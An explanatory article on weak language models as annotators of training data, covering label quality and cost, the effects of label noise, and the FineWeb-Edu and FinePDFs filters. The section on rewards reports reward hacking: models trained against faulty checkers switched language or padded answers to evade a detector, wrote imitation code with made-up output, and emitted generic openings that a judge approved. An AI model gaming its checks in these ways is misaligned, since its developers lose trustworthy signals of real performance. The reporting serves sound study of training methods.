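# Weak language models as annotators of training corpora: label quality, cost and scale

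## What a weak annotator is, and what its labels cost

Data annotation, or labelling, means attaching a judgement to each item in a collection, such as that a restaurant review complains about the service or that a web page would be useful in a classroom. Machine learning requires many labelled examples, because programs learn from them how to make the same judgements. People used to supply nearly all the labels, either as trained specialists or as crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also read a text and return a label.

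An annotator is the person or model that assigns a label to a text. A weak annotator is a model that is cheaper than the best available annotator and less accurate at the labelling task. Developers accept the lower accuracy because a training corpus, the collection of texts from which a model learns, can run to billions of documents, too many to pay experts to read. The weak annotator labels the corpus, and the developers train another model, the downstream model, on the result. How worthwhile this is depends on how much the wrong labels damage the downstream model and what more accurate labels would have cost.

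### One set of reviews, four annotators

For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers, students, a language model and an expert labelled 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier version of the task, they chose which of five categories each opinion was about (food, service, ambience, price or general impression) and marked it as positive, negative or neutral. In the harder version, they also marked the exact words that named the thing being judged, such as "wine", or recorded that no words named it, as in "It tasted really good."

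The crowdworkers came from the recruitment platform Prolific and earned £9 an hour. Three of them labelled each sentence. Students did the same for course credit. The language model was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, whose count is a rough guide to what a model costs to run). It labelled every sentence five times, with thirty worked examples in its instructions. A majority vote decided the final labels for the crowdworkers, the students and the model. The expert, a doctoral student who knew the task well, worked alone and corrected existing labels.

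The table shows how much the members of each group agreed with one another and how well one downstream model, Llama 3.1 8B, did after training on the group's labels. Both are measured by F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Annotator | Agreement, easier task | Agreement, harder task | Downstream score, easier task | Downstream score, harder task | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 | about £0.41 for three people |
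| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 | course credit |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 | at most about $0.0025 |
| Expert | one annotator only | one annotator only | 86.4 | 71.5 | several hours of corrections, no price given |

On the easier task, the choice of annotator made little difference, with 1.5 points between the best and worst downstream scores. On the harder task the gap was six points, and the crowdworkers' labels gave the worst score. Crowdworkers often marked overlong phrases or split one phrase into several, so three of them seldom marked the same words. That is probably why their final set has only 1,040 labels, compared with 1,426 in the expert's and 1,405 in Gemma's. Of the four downstream models, Llama did better with the students' labels than with Gemma's, two did better with Gemma's, and one showed no real difference. On the harder task, every downstream model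 did best with the expert's labels except Gemma, which did best with its own labels.

The annotators differ much more in price than in score. The crowd labels cost about £828 for both versions of the task. For Gemma, Donhauser and colleagues assumed 10,000 tokens per sentence (a token is a word or part of one, and providers bill by the token) at no more than $0.25 per million tokens on their own hardware. They estimated that the same work would cost about $0.36 per sentence on GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model from OpenAI. At these rates, labelling a million sentences would cost roughly £410,000 with crowdworkers, $360,000 with GPT-5.2 Pro and $2,500 with Gemma, so a large saving depends on choosing a cheap model.

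The students' agreement was low on the easier task because two of them misread the rubric, the written instructions for what each label means and when to give it. They marked every category that a sentence left unmentioned as "neutral", when they should have left it blank. Agreement fell to about 51 in two of the five batches and stayed above 81 in the others. The final labels barely changed, because the other two students in a batch could outvote the one who had misread the rubric. The students' set has 61 neutral labels, compared with 56 in the expert's. Gemma's five runs agreed almost perfectly, but they offer much less protection against this kind of error because they all come from one model. If it misapplies the rubric in one run, it will probably do so in all five.

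### Error rate, precision, recall and kappa

The table doesn't report error rates, meaning the share of an annotator's labels that differ from the reference labels. A study treats these reference labels as correct when it scores an annotator, whether they come from people or from a stronger model. Donhauser and colleagues created reference labels for a separate set of 924 test sentences. Two experienced annotators labelled the sentences independently, then discussed their disagreements. The four groups never labelled these sentences, so the study can compare the groups only indirectly, through agreement and the downstream models. Even the two experienced annotators disagreed at first, with an agreement of 87 on the easier task and 72 on the harder one.

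In an invented example of a direct comparison, a model decides whether each of 100 review sentences expresses an opinion on the restaurant's prices, and an expert supplies the reference labels.

| | Expert: price | Expert: not price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: price | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Model: not price | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The model is wrong on 12 + 2 = 14 sentences, an error rate of 14%. Precision is the share of selected texts that belong to the class. The model selected 20 sentences and 8 of them are about price, so its precision is 40%. Recall is the share of the class that the model selected, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.53, or 53 on the scale of the earlier table. Someone who wants to remove every text on some subject from a corpus will care mostly about recall. Someone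 who has more text than they can use and wants to keep only good pages can accept low recall and look at precision.

The error rate alone can mislead badly when a class is rare. A program that answered "not price" every time would be wrong on only 10 sentences and would beat the model above, though it never finds anything. Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement between two annotators after subtracting what chance would produce:

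kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement in the example is 0.86. Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if the model and the expert assigned their labels at random, each in the same proportions as before. Both would pick "price" in 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 of cases and "not price" in 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, for a total of 0.74. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46. Two annotators who always agree have a kappa of 1. The program that always answers "not price" has a kappa of 0, because its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.90.

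### Teacher and student

Running even a cheap general model over billions of documents is expensive, so developers usually have a larger model, the teacher, label only a sample. A smaller model, the student, learns from those labels and then labels the rest. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of filtering web text for quality since 2024.

The work starts with the rubric, and a first draft is rarely good enough. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives the example of scoring how specific a student's study goal is, from 0 ("Prepare for the tutorial") to 2 (a goal that says which articles the student will read, and for when). With the first instructions, a language model scored seven of ten conversations one point too high. Its explanations showed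 that it was also giving credit for goals that were measurable and actionable, which the rubric treats as separate qualities. Unlike a random error, which does not depend on the content of the text, a systematic error like this one recurs for the same kind of text, so a model can learn it as a rule. After several revisions of the instructions, agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa.

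*Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) shows the remaining steps in a grammar tracker for language learners, built for the tutoring company Preply. The annotator reads a sentence that a learner spoke in a lesson, identifies which of 34 grammar concepts the learner attempted, marks the exact words and labels each use as correct or incorrect. The teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, labelled lessons during a pilot using a rubric of 3,810 tokens. It then went over 100,000 of those records a second time with extra evidence, including hints from a conventional grammar parser. It also wrote about 90,000 artificial examples to cover rare concepts and typical mistakes. A rule-based program removed labels that broke the format.

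The student was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters. Because it had learned the rubric from examples, it needed only 375 tokens of instructions, and labelling a lesson cost 6.2% of what it had cost with GPT-5.4. That figure excludes transcribing the lessons and the occasional calls to GPT-5.4 when the student fails. Preply runs the student on the lessons of all its English learners and turns the labels into progress scores. A developer with a training corpus would instead use the labels to decide which documents to keep, or train a downstream model directly on the labels. The usual test of whether the labels helped is a training ablation, which trains otherwise identical models on differently labelled or filtered data and compares their scores.

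### Weak at what, and next to whom

The student labelled more accurately than its teacher, GPT-5.4, when Celikik and colleagues tested both on 689 learner sentences with human reference labels. They counted a label as right only if the concept, the exact words and the verdict all matched. The student reached a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%, compared with 68% and 63% for GPT-5.4 and 74% and 76% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer general model.

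Before training, the same 0.8-billion-parameter model got almost no labels right, and most of its answers did not follow the required format. When Celikik and colleagues trained it on unreviewed labels from its teacher, GPT-5.4, it scored 57% and 45%, clearly worse than GPT-5.4. The gain came from second review, format checks and artificial examples together, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Each version was trained only once, but the gap is large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. Idahl and colleagues found something similar with a 4-billion-parameter labelling model, which agreed with the reference labels more closely than much larger general models did.

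So "weak" is a relative term. The trained student is a weaker annotator than the three people behind each of Preply's reference labels, but a stronger one than GPT-5.4. The task matters just as much. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports on models that scored the structure of spoken stories, which requires piecing together meaning across fragments of speech. The best of them, the large model R1, reached an agreement of 0.79 with human annotators, who agreed with one another at 0.87. The smaller models that a laboratory could run on its own machines did poorly. Nobody had trained them for the task, and Preply's untrained model failed in the same way.

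### How the prices moved

The idea of paying for a language model's labels is about five years old. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* that GPT-3's labels cost 50% to 96% less than human labels for the same downstream model performance on small budgets, but that human labels gave better performance when the budget was large. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) used trained research assistants' labels as the reference in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowdworkers, at under a third of a cent per label.

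*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found similar results on harder material, hate speech on TikTok. About 25,000 labels from a language model cost a tenth as much as 3,800 human labels, and classifiers trained on the model's labels did better than those trained on the human labels in three cases out of four.

Cheap language models have become much cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a fall from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for a much better cheap model in early 2025. The most expensive models show no such steady decline. Researchers disagree about how fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

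For the restaurant reviews, Donhauser and colleagues calculated a cost of $0.36 per sentence with GPT-5.2 Pro, which is consistent with about 9,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, came out in September 2026 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At those prices, the same sentence would cost about $0.0014, less than the upper estimate for running Gemma in-house. It would cost about $0.11 on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list puts at $8 and $40.

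In 2021, Wang and colleagues paid about $0.002 for GPT-3 to label a short film review. That covered roughly sixty tokens, made up of the review and two short examples. A label produced with thirty examples and a vote over five runs now costs less.

The human work around the model has not become cheaper in the same way. Fang and colleagues count the time researchers spend learning the tools, writing instructions and trying out variants, and they warn that labelling by hand can still be cheaper for a small project. Crowd labels for one version of the restaurant task cost about £414, and a few days of a researcher's time would use up the saving from replacing them with a model. Spread over a billion documents, the same few days add almost nothing to the cost of each label.

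## How labelling errors reach the trained model

If a weak annotator labels a page of advertising as useful for teaching, the harm to the downstream model depends on how the developers use the label.

Developers may use a label as a target, training the model on each page together with its label so that it learns to give the same answer for similar pages. Preply's student model learned its grammar labels this way. A target can also be a long text, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem.

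Developers may use the label as a filter to decide whether a page enters the training corpus. The downstream model is then trained on the pages without their labels. A labelling error either adds an unneeded advertisement to the corpus or leaves out a good page.

Developers may also use the annotator's scores as a reward. The model being trained generates texts, the annotator scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The texts change during training, so a mistake that the annotator rarely made at first can become common.

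### Random flips in a target

Take the target first, with two classes: useful pages, coded +1, and the rest, coded −1. The annotator gives the wrong label with probability r, whatever the page contains. The expected label of a useful page is then

(1 − r) × (+1) + r × (−1) = 1 − 2r

and the expected label of any other page is −(1 − 2r). As long as r stays below one half, the labels point the right way on average, but the signal is weaker by a factor of (1 − 2r). The scatter of individual labels around their average does not shrink with it. Averaging over n labels reduces the scatter in proportion to 1/√n, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels for the weaker signal to stand out as clearly as before. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50% the labels carry no information.

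The theory goes back to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), which considers a learner choosing from a finite list of rules. If every label is correct, the learner can discard a rule the first time it disagrees with a label, but a single wrong label can make this procedure discard the correct rule. The learner therefore picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If a share r of the labels is wrong, the correct rule disagrees with that share, and a rule that is wrong on a share d of the texts disagrees with a share r + d(1 − 2r).

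When 20% of labels are flipped at random, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of the texts disagrees with 26%. At a 40% flip rate, they disagree with 40% and 42%. The correct rule still disagrees with fewer labels, but it takes far more examples to tell 40% from 42% than 20% from 26%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) states that random flips preserve the expected ordering of the rules, so the best rule on clean labels is also the best on noisy ones, given enough of them.

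For the restaurant reviews, a label from the expensive model cost about $0.36 and one from Gemma at most $0.0025, so one expensive label costs as much as 144 from Gemma. If we treat the expensive model's labels as error-free, those 144 labels are worth 144 × (1 − 2r)² of them, where r is Gemma's error rate.

| Flip rate | Cheap labels needed to match one clean label | Worth of 144 cheap labels, in clean labels |
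|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 92 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 52 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 23 |
| 40% | 25 | 6 |
| 46% | 156 | 0.9 |

The break-even flip rate is just under 46%, where 1 − 2r = 1/12. By this calculation, an annotator barely better than chance would be worth paying for.

This calculation overstates the weak model's advantage. It needs 144 different texts for every one that the expensive model would have labelled, and extra labels on the same text are a poor substitute when they nearly always agree, as Gemma's do. Training on 144 texts also costs more than training on one. Assuming that the expensive model's labels are error-free favours that model only slightly, because a label with a 5% flip rate is still worth 0.81 of a clean one. The largest distortions come from two other assumptions, that the annotator errs equally often on both classes and that its errors are unrelated to the text.

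### Unequal flip rates

Suppose the annotator misses 40% of the useful pages but never marks a useless page as useful, and that 75% of the pages in a group of similar pages are useful. A model that cannot tell these pages apart should answer "useful" for all of them. But only 0.75 × 0.6 = 45% of them are labelled "useful", so a model that gives the more common label answers "not useful". This model would answer "useful" only for a group with more than 83% useful pages, when the threshold should be 50%.

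Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived the general formula. If the annotator flips a share a of the positive labels and a share b of the negative ones, the cut-off moves from 1/2 to

(1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b)

A model trained on accept/reject labels learns how often the annotator accepts each kind of text. If the model accepts the kinds that the annotator accepts more than half the time, its cutoff is the share of good texts at which the annotator accepts exactly half. Equal error rates on good and bad texts, if below 50%, leave this cutoff at 1/2. An annotator that is too generous, rejecting 10% of good texts and accepting 30% of bad ones, lowers it to one third. When 25% of texts are good, this annotator accepts 45%, and more data doesn't help because it only gives the model a more precise estimate of that 45%.

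The errors are fairly easy to correct because they preserve the ranking of the pages. A group with 75% useful pages still receives a larger share of "useful" labels than a group with 60%. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a study from gamma-ray astronomy, concludes that a model can learn the best scoring function directly from the noisy labels and that only the cut-off is hard to find. A modest set of reference labels is enough to choose the cut-off. A developer who keeps the top-scoring tenth of a corpus does not need the 50% cut-off.

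Natarajan and colleagues instead corrected for the flips during training, for example by penalising mistakes on one class more heavily than on the other. Their methods exceeded 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. All of this assumes that the flip rate depends only on the class. If it also depends on the kind of page, the order can change too.

### Errors that follow the text

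Suppose that 5% of the pages in a corpus consist mostly of tables. The annotator is wrong on 2% of ordinary pages and 80% of table pages, so its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 80% = 5.9%. A student model can easily tell a table from prose. Since most table pages carry the wrong label, the student matches the labels best by getting every table page wrong. Even with unlimited data, which would make it right on every ordinary page, its error rate cannot fall below 5%. If the same 5.9% of labels were instead flipped at random across all pages, enough data could bring the student's error rate below 5%.

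The student does worse than its teacher on the table pages. The teacher mislabels 80% of them, and the student mislabels them all. If the teacher had mislabelled only 40%, the correct label would still have been more common, and the student would have learned it with more data. When the student can recognise a kind of text that the teacher usually mislabels, its error rate has a floor that more data cannot lower.

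Angluin and Laird gave a tighter example, in which two kinds of item both belong to the class. The first kind makes up a tenth of the data and the second makes up the rest. The annotator mislabels 60% of the first kind and 48% of the second. The correct rule, which includes both kinds, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that leaves out the first kind disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner that minimises disagreement will choose that rule, however many examples it has.

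Systematic errors are also hard to detect from the training data. When labels are flipped at random, the correct rule disagrees with exactly the mislabelled share, and Angluin and Laird used this to estimate the error rate without reference labels. In the table example, the trained student disagrees with 2% of the labels on ordinary pages and 20% on table pages, or 2.9% overall. A developer who relied on that figure would estimate the annotator's error rate at half its true value and think the student was nearly perfect.

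In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026), entity taggers trained on a language model's labels scored within about three F1 points of that model, well below taggers trained on clean labels. If the language model's errors were random, a model trained on enough of its labels should outperform it.

### The same error rate with different damage

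*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compared two patterns of error at the same rate. Khan and Misri trained Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a question and picks one of several fixed answers, such as the department that should handle a complaint. A larger language model, Qwen3.8-27B, had written the 2,818 training messages to fit given answers. Khan and Misri kept a message only if a second pass, run without access to the intended answer, produced the same answer.

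They then replaced some of the labels with wrong ones. In the random version, the wrong label could be any other option. In the confusable version, it was always the option that models trained on clean labels most often mistook for the right one, so a question about logging in was labelled as a question about passwords. They did not change the labels of the 1,065 test messages. They also used the same corrupted labels to train a much simpler program, which classifies messages by counting words and word fragments.

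| Wrong labels | Change in Laya's accuracy (points) | Change in the word-count program's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| 20%, random | −3.4 | −6.9 |
| 20%, confusable | −7.4 | −10.1 |
| 40%, random | −8.7 | −19.5 |
| 40%, confusable | not run | −35.1 |

With 20% of labels wrong, confusable errors lowered Laya's score more than twice as much as random errors did. Each Laya figure comes from a single training run, and the result at 10% is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. Khan and Misri also used the test messages to identify the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap. Still, the word-count program shows the same pattern, averaged over three runs.

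Confusable errors do more damage than random ones partly because they are concentrated on one wrong option. On a question with twelve options, random errors at a 20% rate give each wrong option less than 2% of the labels, while the right option gets 80%. Confusable errors at the same rate give the whole 20% to one wrong option. The experiment cannot show how much of the extra damage comes from this concentration and how much from the similarity between that option and the right one.

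Khan and Misri compared the runs with Laya's learning curve on clean labels to estimate how many clean labels would have given the same accuracy. With 20% random errors, the full set was worth 39% as many clean labels, and half the set was worth 34% as many. The two-class formula gives 36%, but the match is partly luck, because most of Laya's questions have more than two options and the estimates are rough. With confusable errors the figure was only 16%. At that rate the 144 cheap labels from the price example would be worth about 23 clean ones, down from 52. They would still be a bargain, but even these confusable errors were mild in that every option kept about 80% of its correct labels, so there was no group of texts like the table pages where the wrong label was more common than the right one.

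Language models' actual errors seem closer to the confusable kind. A model from another family disagreed with the test labels on 33 of the multiple-choice questions and picked the confusable option in 16 of those cases. Picking at random among the wrong options would have given about nine. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) reports the same tendency on a dataset of semantic relations, where a language model's mistakes followed the relationships between the classes, unlike random errors injected at a similar overall rate.

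Studies outside language have found similar results. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites earlier work in which 20% of class-dependent errors lowered test accuracy by up to about 20%, although robust models tolerated uniform errors. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded images and table records, for example by blurring a picture, and let a pool of classifiers label the results, so the errors fell on the items that had become hard to read. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on these datasets in ways that did not appear when similar numbers of errors came from unreliable annotators. A developer who tests such a method only on random flips may therefore overestimate how well it handles a real annotator's errors.

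The evidence is less consistent when the target is a long text. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on data with varying shares of incorrect answers. With only 10% of the answers incorrect, the model did much worse than the original GPT-4o on technical questions and safety. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on solutions to mathematics problems, after using a larger model to add invented formulas and false steps to some of them. Accuracy held up reasonably well until about a quarter of the solutions were flawed, and training only on flawed solutions lowered it by at most 9 percentage points.

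The models' accuracy before fine-tuning may explain much of the difference. GPT-4o was already almost perfect, so bad data could only make it worse. Gemma-2B had more room to improve, and could probably learn something about how to set out a solution even from a wrong one.

### Filters and rare subjects

When an annotator filters a corpus, random errors do less than systematic ones to distort what the downstream model learns. If the annotator randomly rejects 5% of the good pages, the corpus gets slightly smaller and keeps the same mixture. If it rejects every page with a table, the downstream model never learns from those pages, and filtering a larger crawl with the same annotator won't add any.

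Rare subjects cause trouble even when the errors are random. Suppose a developer is looking for documents on a subject that makes up 0.5% of a corpus, using an annotator that is right 95% of the time both on documents about the subject and on all others. In a million documents it produces these results:

| | On the subject | Not on the subject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 4,750 | 49,750 | 54,500 |
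| Not selected | 250 | 945,250 | 945,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,750 of the 54,500 selected documents are on the subject, a precision of about 9%. The annotator mislabels only a small share of the documents on other subjects, but these outnumber the documents on the subject by 199 to 1. Kappa is about 0.15, despite the 95% accuracy. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the annotator would have to label more than 99.5% of the documents on other subjects correctly.

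A selection with this many false positives is of little use for training a specialist model, but it may be good enough for removing the subject from the corpus. Deleting the selected documents removes 5.5% of the corpus, nearly all of it harmless, and cuts the number of documents on the subject from 5,000 to 250. Whether the remaining 250 matter depends on how many documents the downstream model needs to learn the subject.

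A second pass over the selected documents would help if its errors were independent of those in the first. With the same 95% accuracy, it would keep about 4,510 documents on the subject and 2,490 others, for a precision of 64%. But if the subject is virology and the annotator selected articles about computer viruses because it misread the rubric, a second pass with the same model will select most of them again.

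Training a student model on the labels and then using it to select documents can also remove random errors. The labels are right for 95% of documents on the subject and 95% of the others, so a student with enough examples can learn to tell the two groups apart and select a much purer set than the labels would give. The set would still include the articles about computer viruses, because the student would learn to select them too.

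### Rewards and errors that grow

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train language models to reason. The model attempts each problem several times, and a checker, which may be a program or another language model, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then favours the attempts that score above the average for that problem. Checkers accept some wrong answers (false positives) and reject some right ones (false negatives).

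If these errors are random, the theory looks much like that for targets. The strength of the signal is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

which equals 1 − 2r when both rates are r. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that in their mathematical model of training, wrong answers die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below. At exactly zero the model drifts without improving.

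Experiments support this only roughly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of reward errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a 30% flip rate, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. Another study found that flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

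Systematic false positives can do much more harm, because the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that are marked correct. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct checker, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Egashira and colleagues then built particular errors into the checker.

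Random errors mostly slowed the models' learning. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed them. One model switched to Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector.

When the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word, the model's accuracy depended heavily on the word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and mostly still did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote imitation computer code and made up the output, so the checker was rewarding a habit that produced wrong answers.

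The error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept answers within a certain distance of the right one, accuracy levelled off too early. They then narrowed the range to one side of the right answer, which let through fewer wrong answers but produced worse models. They suspect the one-sided range pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

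When a weak model acts as a judge, the model being trained can learn to exploit its errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers with a generic opening. By the end of training, 94% of the outputs from the model it was judging consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Less dramatic errors may not show up in average performance. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that software tests that passed some faulty programs caused no clear loss in overall performance. Yet close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance.

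Using a correct checker for some of the training steps can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty checker and a correct one. Where accuracy had only levelled off, using the correct checker at one step in ten recovered most of the loss. Where accuracy had collapsed, preventing the collapse required the correct checker at every second step.

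## FineWeb-Edu and FinePDFs: one quality score, judged by training on the result

No program can check whether a web page is worth training on, so developers who filter a corpus for quality with a teacher and a student usually judge the scores by training models on the selected pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) published the first large open test of this method in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Meta and Microsoft had already used a similar method to build the unpublished training corpora for Llama 3 and Phi-3.

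### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 snapshots of the web in the public archive Common Crawl. They removed duplicates and obvious junk with fixed rules, such as a limit on repeated lines. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that scored well for educational value.

The teacher was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 on an additive rubric. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and a second if it goes further but is superficial or badly organised. The third point requires coherent text that introduces key concepts from a school curriculum. A page with four points resembles a textbook chapter, and one with five is outstanding teaching material. Penedo and colleagues instructed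 Llama to focus on grade-school and middle-school level so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

The student uses an embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression to turn those numbers into a score. Penedo and colleagues trained only the regression, on 410,000 of the labels. On the other 50,000 pages, the student reached an F1 score of 82% at telling pages with 3 points or more from the rest. If precision and recall were about equal, Llama had scored nearly one in five of the student's selected pages below 3, and the student missed nearly one in five of the pages that Llama had scored 3 or higher. Because Llama's scores served as the reference labels, the F1 score measures the student's agreement with Llama and doesn't account for Llama's own errors.

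Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is $15,000, or a tenth of a cent per million tokens. GPT-6 Luna, the budget model discussed earlier, costs a hundred times as much per million input tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates the student's advantage, because its embedding model takes in at most 512 tokens and so scores a long page on only part of its text, a limit that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) point out in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*

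Penedo and colleagues kept the pages that scored 3 or more. These came to 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

### What the filter gained and lost

In the main training ablation, models with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens from either the filtered or the unfiltered corpus. The filter raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Guessing gets about 25% on MMLU, so the margin over chance rose from about 8 points to 12. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on Matrix, the next best public corpus on this test, needed about 300 billion tokens to reach the same score.

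The filter also changed the mix of subjects. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education, history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, finance, law, entertainment, travel and property. Penedo and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

| Text | Perplexity after training on FineWeb | Perplexity after training on FineWeb-Edu |
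|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Program code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia articles on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| General web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African-American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

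The two Wikipedia rows share an encyclopaedic style, but the filter helped with mathematics and hurt with entertainment, so part of its effect comes from a page's subject. It did the most harm on informal writing, especially tweets in African-American English. These losses are systematic, so a larger crawl would not fix them.

How much the losses matter depends on what the downstream model is for. Penedo and colleagues chose the cut-off of 3 to balance performance on the exam benchmarks with performance on others such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

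### FinePDFs: one teacher, four rubrics

Hugging Face later applied the method to PDF files. These make up only about 0.6% of Common Crawl, but many are long, dense documents such as government reports and manuals. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes the resulting corpus of about 3 trillion tokens.

To choose a teacher, the team had Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, score 10,000 samples. Several candidates scored the same samples, and the team compared their mean squared error, the average squared difference from Claude's scores, which gives large misses extra weight. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, offered the best overall balance across two rubrics, handled many languages and ran fast.

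Mean squared error is a questionable guide here. A candidate that scored every document one point above Claude would have an error of 1, but would rank the documents in the same order and select the same top tenth. A candidate that gave nearly everything a 1 could have a low error if most PDFs deserve about 1, but would be useless for finding the good ones. The reference labels also come from Claude, so avoiding one of Claude's mistakes would increase a candidate's error.

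Qwen3 then labelled about 300,000 samples with each of four rubrics. At its top speed of 14 samples a second on one H100, that takes about six hours per rubric. For each rubric, the team trained a ModernBERT-large student that read the first 2,048 tokens of a document. If the document was long, the student also read the last 2,048 tokens and kept the higher of the two scores. The team then trained models on the documents that passed each filter.

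| Rubric | What earns the top score | Cut-off | Share removed | Result compared with no filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original education rubric | Clear teaching material at school level | 1.5 of 5 | 93.5% | Best of the four |
| Instruction rubric | Questions and answers or instructions, with step-by-step explanations | 3.5 of 5 | 87.7% | Clearly better, but below the original education rubric |
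| Revised education rubric | Advanced research and expert analysis | 3.5 of 5 | 80.3% | Almost no difference, and worse at stricter cut-offs |
| Extraction-quality rubric | Text without garbled characters or broken formatting | 2.5 of 3 | 64.2% | Almost no difference |

With the same teacher, the same kind of student and a similar number of labels, the revised education rubric selected documents that were hardly better for training than the unfiltered collection. The rubric looks like an improvement because its criteria include depth, context and original thinking, and it does not mark down advanced material. A more accurate teacher would not have helped, because the rubric describes the wrong property and the teacher would only have followed it more exactly. Comparing the teacher's labels with reference labels cannot reveal this problem if the reference labels follow the same rubric.

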